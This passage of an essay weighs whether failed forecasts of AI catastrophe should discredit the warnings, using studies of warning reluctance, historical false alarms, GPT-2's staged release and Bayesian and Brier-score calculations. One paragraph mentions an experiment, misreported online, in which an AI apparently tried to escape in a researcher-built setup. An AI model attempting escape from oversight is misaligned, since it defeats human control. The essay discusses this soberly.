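Some evidence also suggests that people already hold back too much. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they feared blame if nothing happened. In one study, 397 Americans imagined they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years. A vaccine would cost $10 billion and prevent millions of deaths. Their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 on a seven-point scale if the public would know their names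 and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. In another study, 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely, severe AI risk than for warning of a likely, milder one, although the study presented both as equally important to prepare for.

These situations were imagined, and the gap in the virus study is moderate, so we can't use the results to estimate how many real warnings have gone unspoken. They do suggest that experts face more pressure to stay silent than to warn. Caviola and colleagues propose letting experts warn anonymously. That might well produce more warnings, but the public couldn't track which experts had been right.

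### Saying it so that others can correct you

People who defend naming a date value the public record it creates. When Yudkowsky complained about the title of *AI 2027*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought that people who believe in such short timelines should say so loudly and publicly, partly so that others treat the problem as urgent and partly so that they can "stand corrected when it doesn't happen". Habryka was not neutral, since he guessed that he had some influence on how the project was done, but his reasoning doesn't depend on the forecast being right. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, a forecaster who privately expected it in 2027 loses no credibility, because nobody knows the forecast was wrong.

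Kokotajlo likewise wants forecasts specific enough for events to prove them wrong. He made such a forecast before *AI 2027*, in a 2021 blog post describing what the world would look like in 2026. He says it held up pretty well, and because he published it, others can check his assessment.

Dates are also useful to critics who think the whole case for danger is evasive. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title would lead readers to expect. These critics have a stake in the argument, since they are answering people who say the critics' own work will destroy the world. Still, it is hard to call someone's case unfalsifiable, at least on timing, once they have named a year.

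Refusing to name a year may not protect a forecaster. In the discussion of the title, one commenter told Yudkowsky that he had already been implying a date. He had made a bet about 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, and he had attacked forecasts centered on 2050 much more often than very short ones. The commenter inferred that Yudkowsky's median for AI able to destroy humanity was between 2028 and 2030. The inference may be unfair to him, but he would do better to give his actual estimate than to leave listeners guessing.

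Correction requires the forecaster to admit the mistake. In April 2022 someone posted an appeal for leaders of the effective altruism movement to raise the alarm about short timelines, and soon withdrew it. The post is now titled *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*. Its author called it "rash and ill-conceived", apologized, and told readers to adjust their view of the author's future opinions accordingly. The author stood by the probabilities given for AGI and withdrew only the call to action. Few public figures correct themselves so thoroughly, and someone who read a warning in a newspaper might never see the correction.

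The honesty argument applies only to people who say what they believe. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 can use the cost-loss rule to defend saying so, but not to defend saying that catastrophe is coming by 2030. The rule can justify warning about an unlikely event, but not exaggerating its probability. If a forecaster gives five separate 5% warnings, we should usually expect all five to pass without a catastrophe. If the forecaster had claimed 90% each time, the chance of five misses would be one in 100,000, and listeners would be right to conclude that something was badly wrong.

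Campaigners can drop the jargon and speak plainly without exaggerating the risk, though the temptation to exaggerate is real. In a debate about how AI safety campaigners should talk, one participant argued that it is very hard to get urgent political action with the hedged language researchers prefer. That may be true, but campaigners should still present a 5% chance as a 5% chance. Understatement misleads people too. Someone who privately thinks disaster is likely shouldn't tell a minister that even a very small chance would deserve attention, as though "very small" were their own estimate.

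Honesty also limits which date a person can name. A forecaster who gives AGI a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and has a median of 2035 shouldn't put 2027 alone in a headline, because most readers will take it as the expected year. "Probably in the 2030s, but possibly next year" is a less striking but more accurate statement of this forecaster's view.

### Waiting for a clearer sign

One reader asked Grace whether warning in 2024, when the available AI seemed like a flattering and not very smart friend, would make people less likely to listen once real evidence came. The cost-loss rule doesn't address this question because it leaves out the option of waiting. If better evidence is sure to arrive while there is still time to act, a forecaster may be better off waiting for it.

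Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, argued that no such evidence would arrive. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Five of eight groups of three real participants did nothing, even when they were coughing. Yudkowsky thought each student was trying to look calm while checking whether the others were worried. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

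Yudkowsky argued that AGI will have no fire alarm. There will be impressive results, but experts will always be able to dispute what they mean. He gave examples of people who were close to an invention and did not see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of eminent AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a high score on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months a paper reported scores of up to 70%, below the 80% the panelist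 had ruled out but above the 50 to 60% they had cited.

If he is right, people who say they will act "later" have no later moment in mind. He suggested they test themselves by imagining a world where everyone agreed AGI was 50% likely within a certain number of years, and agreed on what to do about it. If acting now feels much easier in that world, their hesitation comes from fear of looking foolish and has little to do with doubt about the date.

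Grace (2021) accepted about half of this but rejected its account of fire alarms. People often ignore real ones. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants surrounded by actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. She thought people usually come to take a danger seriously as evidence and arguments accumulate, helped by a few who speak early and put up with the embarrassment. *Beyond fire alarms* lists climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons among the risks that people came to worry about without any single moment that made worrying acceptable.

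Grace argues that an early warning does some good even if the date is wrong, because it makes the next person less afraid to speak. In support of this, Caviola's group found that participants were much more willing to warn about an unlikely disaster if others had already done so. Later events partly support both sides. By November 2026 Christiano could talk publicly about an AI takeover within a year, which would have sounded eccentric in 2017, so opinion had shifted without an alarm. But Tadepalli and others still disputed what the latest evidence meant, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

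His historical cases are less convincing as a guide to timing. He picked inventions that arrived sooner than an expert expected, but Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast shows that experts can also expect an advance too soon. A person can also expect to be surprised by an invention without expecting it soon. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) describes a doctor who warns a patient against an untested drug, sees the patient take 100 mg without harm, and must decide what to say about the next dose. A cautious doctor will speak before the dangerous dose, and so will be too early at least once, but knowing this doesn't tell the doctor which dose will be dangerous.

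Yudkowsky accepted this in 2017, and guessed that the best forecasters of the past had said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" both when it was a day away and when it was decades away. This counts against Habryka's advice, because a forecaster who takes Yudkowsky's guess seriously will have a very wide range to announce and no particular year to put in a title.

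## The case that failed forecasts discredit the warnings

If a danger is grave enough, the cost-loss rule can excuse almost any number of false alarms. To sceptics, this seems to let forecasters be wrong indefinitely. They ask why anyone should keep listening to people whose predictions of ruin keep failing, and many suspect that these people have something to gain.

### A century of failed prophecies

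Most of John Mueller's September 2026 essay is a list of failed predictions of catastrophe. After poison gas was used in the First World War, a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilization. Armies hardly used gas in the Second World War, but after it H. G. Wells wrote that "the end of everything we call life is close at hand". In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading political scientist, said the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Ten years later the Cold War was ending with very little bloodshed. Mueller thinks the alarmists then moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and that AI was the only threat they had left when those fears subsided.

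Other sceptics add forecasts about food and resources. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964, but that an age of obesity came instead. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the things that were supposed to destroy civilization.

Some of the historical comparisons are much weaker. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who takes the extinction risk from AI seriously, looked for these panics and found only narrower fears. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires, which were killing people,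 but nobody seems to have expected either technology to destroy humanity. She did find real fear of the end of the world in 2008, when a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, because he thought it would create a black hole. Physicists overwhelmingly replied that the collider was safe, while AI researchers have given no such assurance about AI.

Her distinction deals with the trains and the collider, but not with Morgenthau, an expert who wrongly predicted something close to the end of civilization. He is therefore a better example for sceptics to cite than the trains.

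Even so, not all of Mueller's examples discredit the warnings. The prime minister was wrong about civilization, but the next war came and killed tens of millions of people, so anyone who had dismissed him entirely would have been badly unprepared. Mueller also approves of a New York Times editorial which argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If such restraint is why nuclear war never came, somebody first had to convince people of the danger.

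Lists of failed extinction prophecies are also flawed because nobody would be left to write one if such a prophecy had come true. They will therefore contain only failures, however dangerous the world has been. This doesn't excuse Morgenthau, because a nuclear war would probably have left survivors who could record that he was right.

### What past false alarms can prove

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, discussed this kind of argument in a 2024 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Someone had argued that people shouldn't fear AI because they used to fear coffee, and coffee turned out to be fine. Alexander tried to find a version of the argument that works.

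The coffee example may be meant to teach humility, since people who were sure of a danger have been wrong before. But one case can refute only someone who claims to be certain, and few people do. The example may instead be meant to remind listeners of other panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games, and so persuade them that most alarms come to nothing. Alexander responds that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin until these had already hurt many people. A sceptic who relies on the panics has to show that they are more common than the neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done this or could.

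Palladium cites global warming as a predicted apocalypse that hasn't happened, while Alexander cites it as a danger that people ignored for too long. Both can be right, because "warming will make the Earth uninhabitable" and "warming will do serious harm" are different predictions. A tally of failed alarms therefore depends on which prediction is counted.

How someone chose the examples also matters. If a sceptic searches for a failed alarm and finds one, we learn almost nothing, because we already knew that at least one existed. An alarm picked at random from all of history would tell us slightly more. Mueller's cases are not a random sample, because he was writing about prophecies that had failed.

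Alexander admits that his own side argues the same way. Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford ruled out nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Yudkowsky tells similar stories about Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi. These stories show that experts can wrongly call something impossible or remote, which is about as uninformative as showing that people can be wrong about coffee.

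The alarm over coffee houses may not have been false. Kings and queens saw them as breeding grounds for revolution, and Alexander notes that people who met in them did help to bring about the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

In a later Astral Codex Ten discussion, a reader objected that people who argue by analogy at least need close analogies. That suggests a way to repair Mueller's argument. A sceptic could collect every warning of worldwide disaster that leading experts gave about their own subject during the twentieth century, and count how many came true. If 3 in 100 had, we should start with a 3% chance that the next such warning is right, and ask for strong evidence before going much higher. The cost-loss rule would still support cheap precautions, but it might no longer support an expensive halt.

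### Warnings as advertising

Ioan Marc Jones, who calls the warnings "criti-hype", says other companies would pay a great deal for a tenth of the newspaper space that AI companies get by frightening people. When he hears a new warning of catastrophe, he wonders whether a company is about to go public. When AI companies ask for regulation, he suspects they want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

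In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport asks readers to imagine Ford behaving the same way. The company publishes a glossy report warning that its F-150 pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and adds that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. If Ford believed its trucks were that dangerous, it would recall them.

If a company would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, its warning is no evidence of danger, but it is also no reason to think the danger is smaller. People would have to judge the danger from other evidence. Sumner (2026) argues in *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers* that even if AI leaders are liars, their products may still be able to cause a worldwide disaster. Jones himself takes seriously the risk of rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure. Many people who give warnings don't sell AI. Russell and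 Krueger are professors, and Coxon left before his shares vested.

Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that many insiders believe their own warnings. But he thinks a decade of these warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists invest billions more each time they hear that AI will kill everyone.

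It is hard to tell whether fear attracts investment. Someone quoted earlier who read financial analysts' reports found that the analysts value AI without counting on AGI. If that is right, investors have plenty of other reasons to buy. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all called for a slowdown within about a week of each other. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, is suspicious of their motives but notes that AI shares fell during the same days. Share prices can fall for many reasons, so this is only slight evidence against the advertising theory.

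Hastings-Woodhouse describes a historical case of a businessman using fear to sell a technology. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who had invested in direct current, arranged public electrocutions of animals to frighten people away from George Westinghouse's alternating current. She notes that Edison was attacking a competitor's product, whereas AI companies warn about their own. The difference is real but smaller than it seems, because a company that says AI is deadly and that its rivals are less careful is also telling customers and governments to trust it over those rivals.

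If the warnings are advertising, a missed date should damage their credibility far more than an honest mistake would, because the public, like the villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", has been misled on purpose.

### Attention taken from present harms

Gary Marcus told Fox Business in October 2026 that AI would lead to deaths and that companies couldn't be left to regulate themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). But he also complains that "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" have made the real problems worse. Elsewhere, he writes that these fantasies have drowned out many calmer predictions.

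Critics on the left and the right agree with him. Lennard calls talk of extinction a "highly convenient" way to avoid addressing harms everyone can already see. In *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems*, the problems the conservative columnist David Marcus (2026) has in mind are social media addiction and algorithmic bias. In May 2026 the hosts and guests of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 were baffled that Bernie Sanders had mentioned data centres and jobs at an event on AI but focused mostly on extinction.

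If these critics are right, a failed forecast damages the forecaster's reputation and also loses the public years it could have used to deal with something else.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which political scientists tested part of this argument. The experiments took place in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

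In two of the experiments, the frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. But this result was borderline after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and the third and largest experiment found no such effect. Participants also considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

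This is good evidence about what people think just after reading a few headlines, but weaker evidence about politics, where attention is scarcer. A senator who spends an afternoon on deepfakes or extinction has less time for the other, even though a voter can worry about both at once.

An earlier comparison looked at new policies, internet searches, funding and the online followings of AI ethics advocates. It found some evidence, none of it conclusive, that attention to extinction had not reduced attention to present harms. Some of Lennard's own examples also suggest this. By September 2026, more than three years after the extinction statement, there was mass opposition to data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

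The person who made that comparison came to think the whole dispute was unimportant, because people who agreed on the size of each risk would also agree on how to divide their attention. This seems right. Whether Sanders is wasting the time he spends on the possibility that AI could kill everyone depends on whether it could, not on how much scrutiny data centres get.

### Looking for the failed predictions

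Guo made her remark about trains during a panel at The New York Times' *DealBook Summit* (2024). The moderator, technology columnist Kevin Roose, said more specifically that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world" and people were starting to discount the predictions. Sacks and Krishnan later made a similar complaint about GPT-5.

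People were still paying attention to the warnings in 2026, even if they had begun to discount them in 2024. Fortune (2026) compared three resignation posts by AI safety researchers and other insiders. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million after two days. Coxon's drew more than ten times as many views as either within days, though views don't show that people believed any of the posts.

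Roose's charge also assumes that somebody had predicted these systems would end the world. In early 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse tried to find out who. She began with five examples of people making the accusation, including Roose, and found that none cited a specific failed prediction. She then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had already proved false.

She received none that met her standard. Several of the supposed predictions were proposals for regulation, which people can support without expecting a disaster.

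Hastings-Woodhouse did concede that some proposals had set their thresholds too low. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI-governance non-profit, classed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ computing operations as able to threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. It wanted developers to have them audited and to withdraw any they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". But Meta had already released a model above the lower limit that summer, and nothing terrible had happened. She called the threshold a mistake that contributed to the cry-wolf effect, though not a failed prediction.

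The protest group StopAI came closer to one. Someone who replied to her said the group had claimed that every model above 10²³ operations risked a sudden takeoff ending in extinction, demanded that companies delete all such models, and later removed this from its website. She couldn't verify the story but found it plausible, and considered it the most straightforward case of crying wolf. She asked critics not to judge the whole movement by its fringe.

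She acknowledged that her search was far from exhaustive. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and her followers mostly shared her views, so the people most likely to have kept a list of failures may never have seen it. Such a search can also miss claims like Yudkowsky's old one that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. That claim falls outside her terms because it isn't about AI, but it is a specific, false prediction from the best-known person in the field.

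Hastings-Woodhouse's standard also misses alarms that mislead without predicting anything. In the comments, a researcher complained that a popular account called AI Safety Memes had made an experiment sound as if an AI had tried to escape in the wild. Another commenter found that the post quoted the researcher almost word for word, omitting only that the researchers had set up the situation. Such a post contains no failed prediction, but readers who later learn about the setup may well feel that someone cried wolf. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged that her definition might be too pedantic.

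She also put a time limit on her defence, writing that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most (by early 2035), it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

The oldest accusation she received concerned GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. People often say OpenAI called it too dangerous to release, then released it nine months later without any disaster.

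OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce abuse and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also expected that other researchers could build something similar. The announcement did not use the words "too dangerous" or mention extinction or an AI escaping human control.

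OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 immediately and larger ones over the following months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explained that this "staged release" was meant to leave time between versions to study the risks and benefits. By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers in a survey gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next largest. Holding the full model back any longer seemed to offer little protection, so OpenAI released it.

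The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019) correctly reported that OpenAI had feared fake news, spam and disinformation. Its headline is a fair enough summary of a decision to withhold a model for fear of misuse, but people repeated it without the article, which made a worry about spam sound like a prediction of catastrophe.

OpenAI deserves some of the blame. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI institute that had adopted a staged release, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the decision as practice for people who might one day build AGI. He thought they would need earlier examples of handling risky research, and that OpenAI had to create some.

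At most, GPT-2 was a false alarm about spam and propaganda. Even that is uncertain, because nobody could have misused the full model before OpenAI released it, and the reassuring evidence came from the smaller versions. Because of the caution, other researchers had to wait nine months for the full model.

### What harmless releases can show

The second part of Roose's charge doesn't depend on anyone's predictions. Each widely used model that causes no disaster is evidence that similar models are safe, and by now there have been many. Anyone who expected GPT-4 to be catastrophic should have changed their mind. But warnings about superintelligence concern systems much more capable than GPT-4, and the evidence weakens as the gap in ability grows.

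How much harmless releases reveal about AI risk also depends on which models companies choose to release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a November Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most capable models can be safely released. If the companies withhold those models, the public will see only the ones that somebody judged safe enough, and a long run of harmless releases will reveal little about the rest. The employees could be wrong about those models, but outsiders would struggle to check that too.

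## How much a missed date should lower trust in a forecaster

How much a missed date should hurt a forecaster's reputation depends on how confident she was. If she gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by a certain year, she thought it probably wouldn't, so the miss should count against her less than if she had said 90%. Counting misses therefore can't settle the argument between sceptics, who think people who keep predicting disaster should lose their audience, and defenders of early warning, who reply that most good warnings are false alarms. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in response to evidence, gives a way to calculate how much the forecaster's confidence matters.

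### What one miss reveals

Suppose there are two kinds of forecaster, calibrated and alarmist. Events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time if she is calibrated, but only 2% of the time if she is an alarmist. A listener thinks a particular forecaster is equally likely to be either kind. The forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and it doesn't arrive.

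If 1,000 forecasters, half of them calibrated and half alarmists, each give a 20% chance to a different event, the event fails to happen for 400 of the calibrated forecasters and 490 of the alarmists. Calibrated forecasters are therefore 400 of the 890 who missed, or 45%. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that the forecaster was calibrated should lower that to 45% after the miss. Trust falls so little because both kinds of forecaster usually miss when they say 20%.

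Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the crowd. The listener starts with odds of 1 to 1 that she is calibrated, and multiplies them by the chance of a miss if she is calibrated (0.80) divided by the chance of a miss if she is an alarmist (0.98). The new odds are 0.82 to 1, or a probability of 45%. If the events are independent, each further miss multiplies the odds by 0.82 again, so five misses in total lower the probability to 27%. She may still be calibrated, since a calibrated forecaster misses five 20% forecasts in a row about a third of the time.

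If she had said 90%, and an alarmist's "90%" events also happen 2% of the time, the multiplier would be 0.10 divided by 0.98. A single miss would lower trust to 9%. About eleven independent misses at 20% would lower it by the same amount.

| Trust beforehand | After one miss at 20% | After five misses at 20% | After one miss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 45% | 27% | 9% |
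| 90% | 88% | 77% | 48% |

A supporter who starts out 90% sure that a forecaster is reliable and a sceptic who starts at 10% will still disagree after watching the same five misses, and neither has reasoned badly. But the supporter should have serious doubts after even one confident prediction fails.

If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it doesn't happen, the drop in trust hardly depends on how inaccurate we assume an alarmist would be. Even if an alarmist's predictions never came true, one such miss would only lower trust in the forecaster from 50% to 44%.

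A correct forecast should change trust much more than a miss does. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance happen ten times as often as events that an alarmist gives the same chance, so one success after the five misses would raise trust from 27% to 78%. A forecaster can earn this credit by predicting the arrival of AGI, but her record on human extinction can only get worse, because nobody would survive to see that she was right.

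### Dates that keep receding

A forecast that always puts AGI about four years away can be consistent, even though it looks like an excuse. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each year, if AGI hasn't yet arrived, it has a 15% chance of arriving. The chance that it still hasn't arrived is 85% after one year, 72% after two, and 50% after about 4.3, so at the start of 2026 her median arrival date is in spring 2030. If 2026 passes without AGI and she keeps the same 15% estimate, her median moves to spring 2031.

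Forecasts with a fixed deadline drift too. The same forecaster would start with a 56% chance of AGI within five years. If nothing happened, she would lower this to 48% after a year, then to 39%, 28% and 15%. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) uses this kind of question to answer Yudkowsky, who had mocked people for revising their beliefs slowly in predictable directions. Rationality only requires that today's probability equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later. Here, next year's figure has an 85% chance of being 48% and a 15% chance of being 100% because AGI has arrived. The average is 56%, so she has no reason to change her estimate today, even though she will probably lower it next year.

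This defence weakens as years pass without AGI. The chance of going ten years without it is 20% if the yearly chance of AGI is 15%, and 82% if the yearly chance is 2%. A listener who started with even odds between the two rates should now give the higher one only a 19% chance of being right. The forecaster should update too. If she also started with even odds, her median date for AGI would have been about ten years away at the start and about 24 years away a decade later, so an honest forecast can move back by more years than have passed.

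A constant yearly chance makes sense if AGI depends on a breakthrough that could come at any time. It makes less sense for a forecaster who extends a trend in AI's abilities until it reaches a certain level. Her date shouldn't move if the trend continues as she expected, so if the date slips by a year every year, she has misjudged either the trend or the level AI needs to reach.

### Revisions and ranges that show bias

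Revisions show bias if they run one way on average, counting the rare large jumps as well as the many small steps. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found in 50 of 51 tests that a revision tended to be followed by another in the same direction. The forecasters could have predicted their own revisions, so they should have moved further the first time. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) studied about 1,200 revisions and found that forecasters took in news slowly, in a pattern that suggested they disliked large, sudden changes.

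The philosopher Joe Carlsmith saw something similar in people's fear of AI. Each time a company releases a better model, such as GPT-4, people who weren't worried become much more worried. If they can predict that the next model will frighten them, they should be more frightened now, unless it might also greatly reassure them.

Revisions to an AGI date can't show on their own whether a forecaster is biased, because AGI is one event and it hasn't happened. The record contains the small steps towards later dates but not the jump to an earlier date that might have balanced them. To test for bias, we need many questions whose answers are now known, such as when AI would pass particular exams or how much money AI companies would earn.

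Date ranges are a good test of a forecaster's calibration. Suppose she gives ten ranges, assigns each an 80% chance of containing the actual date, and misses five. If the questions are independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss five or more only about 3% of the time. If all five events happened after her ranges ended, she probably expects things too soon.

Large swings in a forecast can also be a bad sign. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, by Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, shows that when people revise their beliefs rationally, their beliefs must on average move as much as their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty is the probability multiplied by one minus itself. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 70%, back to 30% and up to 70% again has a total movement of 0.48, but her uncertainty is still 0.21,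 the same as at the start. This could be bad luck on one question, but if it happens on many, she is overreacting to news. The *AI 2027* team moved their dates later and then earlier again, but a few revisions to one forecast are far too few for this test.

### Scoring a forecaster's record

A *scoring rule* turns a record of probabilities and outcomes into a number. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised the best-known one because he worried that forecasters would learn to "play" other systems instead of reporting what they believed. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tried it on forecasts of rain. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains the modern version, which counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average squared difference between these outcomes and the stated probabilities,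 so lower is better.

Lewis gives an example with ten questions. One forecaster says 90% every time, a bolder one says 99%, and nine of the ten events happen. The first scores (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.090. The bolder one scores (9 × 0.0001 + 0.9801) / 10 = 0.098, which is worse, because the extra penalty for the one miss outweighs the small gains on the other nine questions. The bolder forecaster may well look better, though, having been closer on nine of the ten.

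The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards honesty. A forecaster who correctly believes an event has a 20% chance will average 0.16 if she says 20%, 0.18 if she says 5% to avoid sounding alarmist, and 0.25 if she says 50% to get attention.

But Brier scores can mislead when forecasters answer different questions. The alarmist whose "20%" events happen 2% of the time will average 0.05. He would have scored 0.02 if he had said 2%, but 0.05 is still much better than the calibrated forecaster's 0.16, because it is easy to score well on events that almost never happen. NOAA, the American weather agency, warns against comparing Brier scores from different samples for this reason.

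Calibration isn't enough either. Someone who lives where it rains on 30% of days can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecast won't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) examines how forecasters can pass a calibration test while telling people less than they know. It also shows that a truthful forecaster can fail a strict test by chance.

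A fair score has to include the forecasts people have forgotten. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes what happens if people check forecasts only after a disaster. The forecaster who exaggerated the danger looks best, so others learn to exaggerate. Lists of failed prophecies, such as Mueller's, make forecasters look worse than they are because they include only the failures. About four-fifths of a calibrated forecaster's 20% predictions would qualify for such a list.

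Levermore (2023) used the Brier score to look for bias in a 2016 survey of AI experts. Their forecasts for particular tasks scored 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question. They would have scored worse if they had expected each advance to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come sooner by the same factor (0.29). The experts therefore had no large bias in either direction on these tasks.

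### When a miss should count against other people

A miss should lower trust in other forecasters if they relied on whatever went wrong. Suppose Ana and Ben extend the same trend, and a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that it is a sound guide. Ana gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and Ben's date is 2029. If Ana misses, trust in the trend falls to 9%, as in the earlier example, and trust in Ben's forecast should also fall, even though his date hasn't arrived. If Ben had used unrelated evidence, Ana's miss shouldn't change trust in his forecast. If the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that Ben used Ana's trend, trust in his forecast should fall to about 30%.

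The same reasoning limits how much credit people should get for agreeing. Ten forecasts based on one trend are worth little more than one.

Sometimes every forecaster misses for a reason nobody could have predicted. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) discusses how surprises that come after economists submit their forecasts push all their errors in the same direction. If a war cut off the supply of advanced chips in 2027, nearly every short AI timeline would turn out wrong, but we would learn little from this about which forecaster had the best judgement.

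People who doubted the date should gain trust, including those who are just as worried about AI. If Ana gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2027 and a colleague gave it 20%, the colleague gave a miss eight times the probability that Ana did (0.8 against 0.1). Toner, who feared being blamed for other people's short timelines, would deserve no blame for such a miss, while an organisation that had checked and endorsed Ana's forecast would deserve some. Bill Gates's failed prediction about spam, which Jones held against Coxon's warning, has no bearing on AI risk because the two predictions share neither data nor a model.

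When some forecasts prove wrong, people may dismiss even the reliable ones. One forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) complained that after some errors, "All forecasts get tarred with the same brush".

### What is left of the warning

A missed date refutes only one of the four claims in the warning "AI could destroy us by 2030, so we must act now", the one about the year. How much it weakens the claim that such AI will eventually arrive depends on how much probability the forecaster put on arrival by 2030. Suppose she gives AGI a 90% chance of ever arriving, including a 30% chance by 2030. If 2030 passes without AGI, 30 of her 100 percentage points are ruled out, and 60 of the remaining 70 are on a later arrival. Her chance of AGI ever arriving falls only to 86%. If she had put 80% on arrival by 2030, with the same 90% overall, only 10 of the remaining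 20 points would be on a later arrival, and the chance would fall to 50%.

A missed date should barely change the mind of someone who has studied the arguments that AI at that level would be dangerous, since nobody has tested that claim yet. But many people accept the claim because they trust the forecaster. Suppose a listener would put the chance of serious danger at 40% if the forecaster is calibrated and 10% if she is an alarmist, and thinks the two are equally likely. The listener's overall estimate is then 25%. If the forecaster gave AI a 20% chance of reaching that level by a certain date and it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 23%. If she gave it a 90% chance, the estimate falls to 13%. Overconfidence about the date can therefore roughly halve a listener's estimate of the danger, even though the date and the danger are separate questions.

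The case for preparing now survives if the remaining forecast still includes a fair chance of AGI before the preparations could be finished.

### Why experts may not report what they believe

All these calculations assume that the forecaster reported her real estimate, but Ottaviani and Sørensen argue that concern for reputation gives experts a reason not to.

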